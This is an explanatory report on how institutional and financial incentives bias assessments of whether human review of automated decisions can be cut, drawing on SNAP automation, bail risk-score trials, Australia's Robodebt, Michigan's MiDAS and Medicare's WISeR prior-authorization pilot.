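# Institutional incentives that bias assessments of whether human oversight is needed

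## What it means to assess whether human review is needed

Organisations that let software make or prepare decisions must decide how closely people will check its work. Many first run a study, such as a pilot, a trial, an audit or a calculation of costs. An *oversight assessment* is any study used to decide whether to keep, reduce or remove human checking. The body that commissions it, the firm that sells the software and the people who grade the results often stand to gain from a particular answer, and this can shape the result even if nobody lies.

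*Human review* means that a person checks an automated system's output and can change or stop it, before or after it takes effect. *Human oversight* is the broader supervision of the system through review, monitoring, appeal and shutdown. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a rule that a person must review every case is little evidence of effective oversight until someone measures whether the reviews make harm less likely or less severe.

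### Where a person can check a benefit claim

About 36 million Americans receive food assistance through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). *USDA expands flexibility, encourages program integration in SNAP administration*, an Augusta Free Press article, reports that federal law requires state civil servants to certify each household. But software now does part of the related work. In Michigan, a system called MiCARA combines AI with fixed rules to flag possible errors before a worker approves a case, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

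The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program, described other arrangements in its memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025). In Georgia, a bot fills in some renewal applications and marks mismatches, and a state worker then reviews the case and renews it. Illinois lets a bot process a household's periodic report without a worker if the household reports no change. In Texas, a bot compares case files with death records and, if it finds a perfect match for a one-person household, starts a notice of adverse action.

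In Georgia, nothing happens until the worker acts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate, and contrast it with a switch, where the process runs by default and a person may step in. Giving a worker an hour to veto a notice is a switch, because the notice goes out if the worker is too busy to respond.

Checks can also come after a decision. A supervisor can review a sample of finished cases each week, which will improve later decisions but usually comes too late for the households in the sample. An auditor can review a whole year of cases. Households can also appeal, and a 2024 USDA framework for benefit programs includes appeal to a human reviewer. Appeals can correct an individual case, but only if the claimant complains. People may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence of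 accuracy, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out.

### The main forms of assessment

In a pilot with parallel human review, staff and software work through the same cases and an evaluator compares the results. A controlled trial goes further by randomly assigning cases to different treatments. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between release on a signature and cash bail. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation from a risk score, and analysed 1,891 cases.

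A retrospective audit examines decisions that have already taken effect. Michigan's unemployment system MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. Blake reports that when the state reviewed 22,000 fraud determinations, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them. Such audits can produce very clear findings, but only after the harm has happened.

An impact assessment forecasts the effects of using a system. For example, states that want to use AI in SNAP must ask for approval and explain how they expect it to affect access to the program, privacy and the duties of state staff. USDA also asks how they will monitor accuracy and audit individual actions when a claimant appeals. Cost studies estimate how much each additional check helps. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, model a system that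 accepts or rejects the cases it is confident about and sends the ambiguous ones to people. In some regions of their simulations, more review adds almost no accuracy.

In practice, assessments combine these forms. A state that wants to automate in a way that conflicts with the program's statute needs a demonstration project. USDA requires such projects to have a robust evaluation and be cost-neutral, so budget is a criterion from the start. USDA has also invited projects that test certification by people outside the state civil service, and these pilots examine who must make the decision.

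All of them are limited by outcomes that nobody observes. If a judge sets cash bail, no one learns how the arrestee would have behaved if released on a signed promise to return, so a needlessly harsh decision never shows up as an error. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Randomisation let Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the difference between judges with and without the score. But no court used the score alone, so they could calculate only upper and lower bounds for that arrangement.

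### Three questions behind one verdict

The question of whether human review is still needed combines three others: whether the system is better than a person working alone, whether a person adds anything to the system, and whether a better-designed review would add more.

Suppose, as an invented example, that software decides 1,000 claims and gets 40 wrong, while a caseworker deciding the same claims alone gets 80 wrong. If the caseworker then reviews the software's decisions, corrects 15 errors and makes 5 correct decisions wrong, 30 errors remain. The review is worth having even though the caseworker is less accurate alone. If the caseworker instead corrects 5 errors and makes 15 correct decisions wrong, the total rises to 50 and the review does harm. Comparing the separate error counts of 40 and 80 doesn't show which will happen. Nor would a total of 30 or 50 after review show how well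 the same caseworker could do with more time, or with only the hundred most doubtful claims.

Most published experiments cannot be used to distinguish these situations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two working separately. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. A sponsor can therefore find plenty of research showing that AI helps staff, but very little on whether adding staff improves on what the AI does alone.

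Whether people or the AI perform better seems to matter a great deal. An earlier review of mostly older systems, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found gains from combining the two when people were the better performers and losses when the AI was. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the gain as 0.46 and the loss as 0.54. These figures are averages over very different tasks, and average performance can hide how many of the rare, serious errors a reviewer stops, so they don't show that review should disappear as systems improve. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the variation between experiments limits what the pooled figures imply for any particular application.

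In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the judges added something to the tool. The score alone misclassified more arrestees than the judges did on two of the three outcomes, failure to appear and new violent crime, and seeing the score did not measurably improve the judges' decisions. Judges went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. These are interim data on one simple scoring formula, and they are weak evidence about current AI systems.

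Sponsors can most easily skip the question of whether a redesigned review would do better, since answering it means building something that does not yet exist. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which AI advises and a person decides, with one in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The study recombined more than 41,000 recorded judgments from ten datasets. Judging separately was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points but required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. The same procedure can reduce human work when the alternative is a majority vote of people. In that comparison, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found it up to 10 points more accurate, with 28 to 44 percent fewer human choices.

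In the Berger result, separate judgment was more accurate overall than the advice arrangement, but about 12 points less accurate in the cases where the AI was wrong. The overall advantage arose because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. An agency that wants the most correct decisions should probably prefer separate judgment, but one that keeps people mainly to stop the AI's mistakes might reasonably reject it on the same data.

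Smaller design choices can also change the result, so a poor result for one form of review is evidence only about that form. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), dividing cases between people and AI by the AI's confidence improved accuracy, while showing human raters everything the AI assistant had produced made them worse at the task.

### Reviewers who change nothing

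*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that systems that give direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and that these people then missed even obvious errors. A short pilot would record the gain in speed but might well end before people became less vigilant.

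*Nominal review* is review by people who lack the time, information or authority to change outcomes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight". The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a person does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). Crick also summarises Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that these policies often assign people checks they cannot reliably perform, and so give false reassurance about flawed systems.

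Both problems make the results of an assessment hard to interpret. If reviewers change one decision in a thousand, the system may be almost always right, or the reviewers may have twenty seconds per case and a target to meet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions. Frequent corrections also prove less than they seem to, since some may be wrong, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reading individual cases alongside the counts.

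An organisation can give its reviewers too little time, measure their performance, correctly find that they catch nothing, and then abolish review. That finding does not justify abolishing review, because nobody tested reviewers who had enough time to look.

### Two mistakes and who pays for them

One possible mistake is to remove review that was preventing harm. The harm falls mainly on the people subject to the decisions, such as a family that loses its food money or a worker falsely accused of fraud. It also may not appear in the figures that officials watch. SNAP's main error rate covers overpayments and underpayments, but not eligible people who were wrongly turned away by a state, since officials count them separately. A finance expert whom Blake interviewed said a state could therefore improve its error rate while an eligible family goes without benefits.

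The other mistake is to keep review that prevents no harm. The organisation pays salaries for it, and claimants wait longer. Such review can also do harm, though it is sometimes treated as harmless caution. Reviewers can overturn correct decisions, and an ineffective check can reassure people about a bad system. Unneeded checks also use up reviewers' attention, and overly frequent requests for approval can lower the quality of review, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes about software agents.

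How to weigh the two is partly a value judgement, so data cannot settle it. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced a similar choice over bail, where someone has to decide how many needless bail orders are as bad as one mistaken release. Their method shows which weights favour the judge, which favour the algorithm, and which leave the evidence ambiguous. They also had to choose a default, and their rule keeps the judge's decision unless the algorithm would do better even in the worst case consistent with the data. An evaluator who put the burden of proof on the judge could recommend replacing the judge on the same evidence.

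### Who gains from which answer

Six parties usually have a stake in the assessment. The SNAP examples illustrate them, although officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their systems assist caseworkers and do not replace them.

| Party | In SNAP | Gain if review can go | Gain if review must stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, who commissions or pays for the assessment | State agency | Lower staff costs, faster processing | Protection from blame, no reorganisation |
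| Vendor | Software company | Larger savings to advertise | A person who carries responsibility for errors |
| Evaluator | Internal team, consultant or university | Further work from a sponsor who wanted savings | Further work from a sponsor who wanted caution |
| Reviewers | Caseworkers | Relief from tedious checking | Jobs and professional standing |
| Regulator | USDA | Credit for a cheaper, quicker program | Less exposure if the system fails |
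| People affected | Claimants | Faster decisions | A chance that someone catches an error in time |

The sponsor's financial stake can be large. Under a recent federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs that the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, and 35 states could have to contribute based on that year's figures. Nevada has spent about $1 million on error-detection software from the company SAS, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

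In Blake's account, much of the early evidence comes from the software's buyers and sellers. A senior Michigan official told state senators that MiCARA had performed 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, which is less than $9 per review. The state has not disclosed how often the system wrongly flags a case. For Nevada, SAS reported that the software had helped find $130,000 a month in overpayments. These figures may all be accurate, but they are also the ones a buyer and a seller would choose to publish.

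Claimants rarely commission studies. The American Public Human Services Association, which represents the agencies that administer SNAP, held three focus groups with current or recent recipients. Based on these groups, APHSA (2025) recommended that skilled people take part at every stage. The sample was small, and the facilitators had told participants that policy did not allow AI to make decisions.

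### How an interest gets into a result

*Motivated design* means choices in planning, running or reporting a study that favour the result someone wants, whether or not they are deliberate. A manager who deletes a bad month from the data is manipulating the study deliberately. Self-serving judgement is harder to see. An analyst who hopes a pilot will succeed has to decide whether an ambiguous case counts as an error, or whether a failure in the first week was a temporary start-up problem, and each time leans a little towards the hoped-for answer while sincerely believing the decision is fair.

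Citing only the studies that suit a conclusion can mislead even if every study is well conducted. Suppose twenty agencies each test a system that is no better than what they have, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a favourable result by luck. There is about a 64 percent chance that at least one test will be favourable. A vendor could then describe that result accurately and leave out the others.

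Penalties for fraud address only the manager who deletes the data. Honest people need other protections against bias, and some recognize this. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to review the research, then checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They described this as a sanity check and called for larger independent audits. Crick opens an essay on human oversight by disclosing a job at the government department whose guidance the essay discusses. Such disclosure helps readers look for bias but does not correct it.

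Incentives can bias an assessment toward finding that human review is needed or that it isn't. For example, a manager who wants to protect a team of reviewers can count every decision they changed as an error caught, without checking how many of those decisions were originally right.

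## How cost pressure changes the calculation

A manager who has to decide whether to keep human review can start with two amounts: what it costs to have someone check a case, and how much loss the checking prevents on average. The second amount depends on three quantities. The error rate, *p*, is the share of the system's outputs that contain a harmful error. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer stops. The loss, *L*, is the average harm from an error that gets through, expressed in money. Review pays for itself when

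cost per case < *p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose that review costs 5 dollars a case, the system is wrong in 2 percent of cases, reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, and each uncaught error costs 2,000 dollars. In 1,000 cases there are 20 errors, and reviewers catch six of them, preventing 12,000 dollars of loss. Reviewing all 1,000 cases costs 5,000 dollars, so review is worth keeping.

These reviewers miss 14 of 20 errors, which would look terrible in a performance report, but they are worth more than twice what they cost. With these figures, review is worth its cost as long as reviewers catch more than 12.5 percent of errors. Finding that reviewers miss most errors is therefore not enough to justify removing them.

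### Wrong reversals and rare losses

The formula overstates the benefit if reviewers also overrule outputs that were right. Write *w* for the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule, and *M* for the average loss each time. The benefit of review is then

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *M*

In the example, 980 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, and a reviewer may wrongly reverse some of them. If each wrong reversal also costs 2,000 dollars, three would reduce the total benefit of review from 12,000 dollars to 6,000, which is still more than the review costs. A fourth would reduce the benefit to 4,000 dollars, which is less than the review costs. The reviewer would then have changed ten decisions, six correctly and four wrongly, and a manager who counted all ten as errors caught would report a benefit of 20,000 dollars.

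The average loss is easy to underestimate when a few errors account for most of the total. Suppose one error in 100 costs 100,000 dollars and the others cost 1,000 each, which again gives an average of about 2,000. A pilot of 500 cases would contain about ten errors, with roughly a 90 percent chance that none would be expensive. The evaluator would then estimate the average loss at 1,000 dollars per error and the benefit of review at 6 dollars per case. One wrong reversal per 1,000 cases would be enough to tip that estimate against review.

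### Losses that fall on other people

The calculation so far counts every loss, whoever suffers it, but an institution's budget includes only the losses it has to pay for. Suppose an agency compensates every claimant who appeals against an error, but only one wronged claimant in five appeals. The agency then bears 400 dollars of the average 2,000-dollar loss. Review saves it 2.40 dollars a case but costs 5 dollars, so review looks wasteful to the agency. If the agency ends review, it saves a net 2.60 dollars a case and claimants lose 9.60.

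The agency's share of the loss depends on the kind of error. If software overpays a claimant, the agency loses the money, but if it underpays them or wrongly accuses them of fraud, most of the loss falls on the claimant. An agency under pressure to save therefore has a reason to keep looking for overpayments but stop checking refusals and accusations. This doesn't require anyone to be callous, since an analyst told to count savings to the agency will correctly calculate 2.40 dollars.

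### When reviewers have too little time

Suppose the full 2,000-dollar loss is counted again, but the reviewers have taken on other duties and their catch rate has fallen to 10 percent. The software's error rate is unchanged, but the reviewers now stop two errors in 1,000 cases instead of six. The benefit of review falls to 4 dollars a case, which is less than its 5-dollar cost.

This result depends on the cost staying at 5 dollars per case. If the overload comes from giving each reviewer three times as many cases, the cost falls to about 1.67 dollars per case, and even hurried review is worthwhile. An evaluator who combined the catch rate of hurried reviewers with the cost of unhurried ones would wrongly reject it. An institution could also respond to a low catch rate by adding staff instead of removing review. Raising the rate from 10 back to 30 percent adds 8 dollars of benefit per case,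 so the extra staffing is worthwhile if it costs less than 8 dollars per case.

An agency short of money can easily miss this and enter a loop. It cuts staff or lets caseloads grow, the remaining reviewers catch fewer errors, and someone then measures their performance and uses the poor result to argue for removing them. Catch rates can also fall because reviewers stop expecting errors as a system improves. There is little evidence of the complete loop. In the best-documented case, in Australia, officials treated the shortage of reviewers as an argument in itself.

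### Robodebt: what the compliance officers did

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Those benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. DHS compared the income people had declared with annual figures from the tax office. Where the two disagreed, it could divide the annual figure evenly across the period of employment.

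In an invented case, someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The annual total of A$13,000 averages A$500 across the year's 26 fortnights. The claimant therefore appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, though every declaration was true.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in 2023. Its overview, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the older process. Each year, compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed payment records. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances,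 often with the recipient's agreement.

Under Robodebt, DHS could raise a debt from the tax figure alone. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not reply, the system automatically averaged their income and added a 10 percent penalty. The planners left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

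The officers had been doing careful work on a fraction of the files. In November 2014 Jan Bailey, a DHS manager, wrote that the department had mismatched records for 260,000 customers from the latest financial year but the resources to review only about 30,000 of them. Her email appears in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission. A draft proposal the next month included a promise to deal digitally with "a pool of residual work which currently exceeds our capacity". DHS had too few officers to review the files and chose a method that needed hardly any, although nobody had shown that the officers missed errors.

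### How the savings entered the budget

Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for the proposal, estimated in November 2014 that it would save close to A$1 billion over four years. By January 2015 a draft brief for the minister put the gross savings at A$1.2 billion, more than enough to pay for every other proposal in the brief. In the version that went to Cabinet, the estimate was A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, about A$1,270 each. In May the government adopted a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

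The forecast assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies would become debts. As the Royal Commission pointed out, a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years. The remaining files were likely to yield much less on average. The savings also depended on keeping staff out of the process, so restoring the officers would have raised costs and removed many of the debts.

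When a recipient paid a debt that did not exist, the payment counted as money recovered. Until the refunds began, DHS's share of the loss in the formula was therefore in effect negative, and a reviewer who caught such an error would have made the program look less successful.

In one analysis before the launch, DHS staff found that averaging incomes for 2010–11 produced an overpayment in 94 percent of cases. Another document recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 percent. These figures measured how much debt the method would generate, not how much of it people really owed. To find that out, someone would have had to compare a sample of averaged debts with payslips or employers' records, which compliance officers had been checking for years.

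DHS also ran a pilot and a manual version in 2015. Only about 40 percent of the people it wrote to made contact, so it could have expected to average most people's incomes by default. But it never properly evaluated the results. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, it began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By late January 2017, according to its own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. DHS had therefore removed the officers without properly assessing whether oversight was needed, even though its pilot had already revealed one of the main problems.

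### Legal advice and internal warnings

The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, had objected early. In November 2014 a DSS policy officer wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the department could not let such debts reach a tribunal. In December its lawyers advised that the debts might be inconsistent with the law. A brief to ministers in February 2015 stated that the scheme would need legislative change. Yet by early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

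New legislation would have put the plan before parliament, where the Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition. The debate might have served as a rough assessment of whether human oversight was needed, because people with no stake in the savings could have asked how often averaging gave the wrong result.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell intentionally misled DSS officers by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. The contributing factors it listed included an unrealistic timetable and unreasonable pressure from a superior to deliver the measure within its early cost predictions. It cleared the minister, Scott Morrison, who had 51 proposals in the same budget submission and relied on departmental advice. The Royal Commission had judged Morrison more harshly, finding that he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to ensure that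 Cabinet was properly informed. The prime minister quoted this finding in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

Warnings continued after the launch. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a frontline employee, emailed the head of DHS about a "very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. That month Data61, part of the national science agency, began work on a report that covered error rates in the tax office's data. The report might have supplied some of the missing evidence, but the data Data61 received contained an inadvertent error, and the report was of limited use.

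Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS corrected those individual cases but did not refer the rulings to DSS for a possible appeal, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made it easier for DHS to continue. An error therefore cost DHS money only when the person affected understood it well enough to appeal, much like the agency in the example that hears from one wronged claimant in five.

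In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but DSS did not have the advice finalised or act on it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence.

### What outside reviewers learned

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. DSS supplied a new legal opinion that defended averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that DHS had since changed the process to meet the objection.

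In an April report to which DHS employees contributed a good deal, the Ombudsman accepted that the system produced accurate debts from the available information. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The outside review made the scheme easier to defend because the Ombudsman depended on the departments for essential facts.

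DHS also hired the consultancy PwC in February 2017, for about A$854,000 before tax. PwC's scope did not include the accuracy of averaged debts. In March a DHS official wrote that a superior wanted to know how to "increase revenue while minimising outlays", and a PwC partner noted that the department expected to fall well short of its savings targets. By late April the same partner was asking how far the firm was promoting a senior official's message instead of presenting its own analysis.

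PwC's 106-page draft recommended redesigning the implementation and revising the forecast savings. DHS paid the full fee but never received the report, and neither organisation has a written record of why. The Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, told PwC not to deliver it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but not by Campbell or the other three. Deliberate deception therefore explains some of what happened, but haste and pressure to save money also shaped decisions by people the investigators cleared.

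### Repayment and reform

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide told the Royal Commission how the scheme had affected their sons. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion over its life, according to AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The Commission put its savings at A$406 million and the cost of running, suspending and unwinding it at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. That figure excludes the wider costs to society, which the Commission did not try to measure.

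The government therefore bore some of the loss, but the refunds came about five years after the forecast savings had entered the budget. Recipients bore much of the rest. In a first round of class-action payments in late 2022, 54 percent of recipients got less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. A further settlement covers about 125,000 people (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In September 2026 parliament passed a law on the treatment of those payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

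According to Services Australia, the successor to DHS, the government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle in November 2023. The government set aside A$22 million over four years to carry them out, and the responsible minister promised thousands of permanent staff (InDaily Queensland, *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink*, 2023).

By February 2026, officials had told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that several of the most relevant changes were in place. Budget proposals must now state whether they need new legislation to be lawful, and must include any legal advice on that point. Departments must document the assumptions and data behind their forecasts of savings from compliance measures. Agency heads also have a statutory duty to make their agencies assist the Ombudsman.

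Rules for automated decisions have moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require risk assessments and generally bar automating discretionary judgements. It was still before parliament that month, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has begun its own effort under the Attorney-General.

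These reforms would make it harder to hide a legal objection or invent a savings figure. But none of the Royal Commission's recommendations requires an agency to measure what human reviewers catch before removing the reviewers, so a department could document its assumptions faithfully and still assume that the reviewers contribute nothing.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Before Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud decisions, its staff also struggled to handle claims during the Great Recession, when unemployment in the state exceeded 14 percent. State auditors estimated that overpayments and fraud the agency failed to catch had cost taxpayers $260 million, though the agency disputed the findings (Michigan Public, 2011). The estimate measured the state's losses but not how many innocent claimants an automated search for fraud might accuse.

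MiDAS, the system behind the false fraud accusations described earlier, decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, which implies they had not routinely done so before. The state auditors reported in 2016 that the agency needed to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them.

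Later reviews produced very different error rates. In May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In the review that Blake describes, the rate was 93 percent. The rate evidently depends heavily on which cases were reviewed, and neither figure should be used as the error rate for the whole system.

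The case for review is strong even at the lower rate. If 47.5 percent of accusations are wrong and a reviewer catches only one in ten of them, a 5-dollar check pays for itself once a false accusation does more than about 105 dollars of harm. With penalties in the tens of thousands, no plausible estimate of staff costs could have justified leaving such cases unchecked if the claimants' losses were counted.

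Automation did not reliably protect the state's money either. Auditors later examined a 20-month period and found that the agency relied extensively on MiDAS but had not programmed it correctly, and that it had set penalties too low at least 49.4 percent of the time. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency may have missed $840 million in penalties as a result. In December 2023 the agency said that it would replace its old computer system (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

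It is unclear whether Michigan compared MiDAS with the decisions of experienced staff before relying on it. The state measured both error rates only after accusing the people involved.

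## How contracts and purchasing rules pass the pressure on

When an agency pays a company to check cases, the contract gives the company its own financial stake in whether people stay involved. The company can lose money on human review that benefits the agency and the public, or make money on review that achieves nothing.

### Four ways to pay for the same check

Suppose a company uses software to handle 1,000 requests for an agency, and the software proposes refusing 200 of them. An employee checks each refusal and reverses 30 that were wrong. At $20 per check, this costs the company $4,000, but the effect on its income depends on how the agency pays the company.

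| Payment method | Invented terms | What the check costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $50,000 for the whole job | $4,000 |
| Cost of review | All costs, plus a set fee | Nothing |
| Volume | $50 per request | $4,000 |
| Share of savings | $300 per refusal that stands | $13,000 |

A company paid a fixed fee funds every human check out of its own margin, so it benefits from evidence that fewer checks would be enough. Payment by volume creates the same pressure to spend less time on each case, and also gives the company a reason to argue that its system should handle more kinds of cases.

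Contracts that reimburse the cost of review remove the pressure to reduce it and can create pressure to add more. A company with more reviewers has a larger contract and little reason to find out whether those reviewers catch anything.

Checking refusals is especially expensive for a company that is paid a share of savings. The company pays the $4,000 and also loses $9,000 because 30 refusals are overturned. If the employee checked approvals instead and turned some into refusals, the company would earn more. It therefore gains from finding that its refusals are reliable and its approvals need closer checking.

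A company may resist these incentives because it worries about losing the contract or being sued, or because its reviewers have their own professional standards.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its traditional form has rarely used prior authorization, which requires doctors to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing prior authorization in six states in January 2026. The test covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections for back pain. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), will run until the end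 of 2031.

TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists the six technology companies that review the requests: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. A doctor may treat a patient without asking first, but Medicare then holds the claim while the same company reviews it.

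CMS had good reasons to try to reduce unnecessary care. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors can earn more by providing treatment that patients do not need. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites an evaluation of prior authorization for regular, non-emergency ambulance rides, which found no adverse effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

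Medicare's regular contractors did those ambulance reviews, however, and Medicare pays them for the cost of reviewing. Under WISeR, companies instead receive a share of the spending they prevent, which CMS called "a novel payment approach". The ambulance results are therefore weak evidence about how WISeR's reviewers will behave.

### How a refusal becomes a payment

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the rule. For each refusal that qualifies, the company receives

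regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The *regional benchmark* is the average amount Medicare pays in an area when a patient receives the service. CMS normally calculates it from the previous 12 months of paid claims, adjusted to current prices. It includes most other items billed for the same day and leaves out the patient's share. When a service is refused, CMS counts the whole benchmark as savings, without subtracting the cost of any treatment the patient receives instead.

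The *discount* removes savings that Medicare was already making. It equals the share of 2025 claims for that service in the state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary. The *payment rate* is 25 percent for every service and state. The *quality multiplier* depends on a score for measures such as accuracy and speed. A company that scores at least 85 percent receives the full payment, one that scores between 60 and 84 percent receives 95 percent of it, and one that scores below 60 percent receives 90 percent.

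Implanted electrical nerve stimulators can serve as an example. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) found that Medicare paid an average of $17,200 nationally in 2024 when a patient received a stimulator service. If that were the regional benchmark and the discount were 10 percent, an invented figure, the payment for one refusal would be

$17,200 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $3,870

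The company would receive $3,483 with the lowest quality score, and nothing if it approved the request. Medicare would keep $11,610 of the new savings after paying the company in full.

If the company denies a claim after a doctor has treated the patient, CMS uses the amount of that claim instead of the regional average. The rest of the calculation is the same.

In practice, the company is paid for each refusal, although CMS describes the payment as a share of savings. If a doctor stops requesting a useless procedure because of the program, Medicare saves money but the company earns nothing. The company may also refuse a request for technical errors or too little documentation, and the guide's payment criteria do not exclude these refusals if the request contains certain basic data. It could therefore earn $3,870 for refusing a request because the doctor's office did not send a missing page.

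### How far the safeguards offset the incentive

A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A human therefore reviews the decisions in which a mistake could deprive a patient of treatment. But the company supplies the clinician and earns money from a refusal only if the clinician confirms it. A clinician who spent thirty seconds on each file might satisfy the rule while providing only nominal review. To tell whether this is happening, CMS would need to know how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

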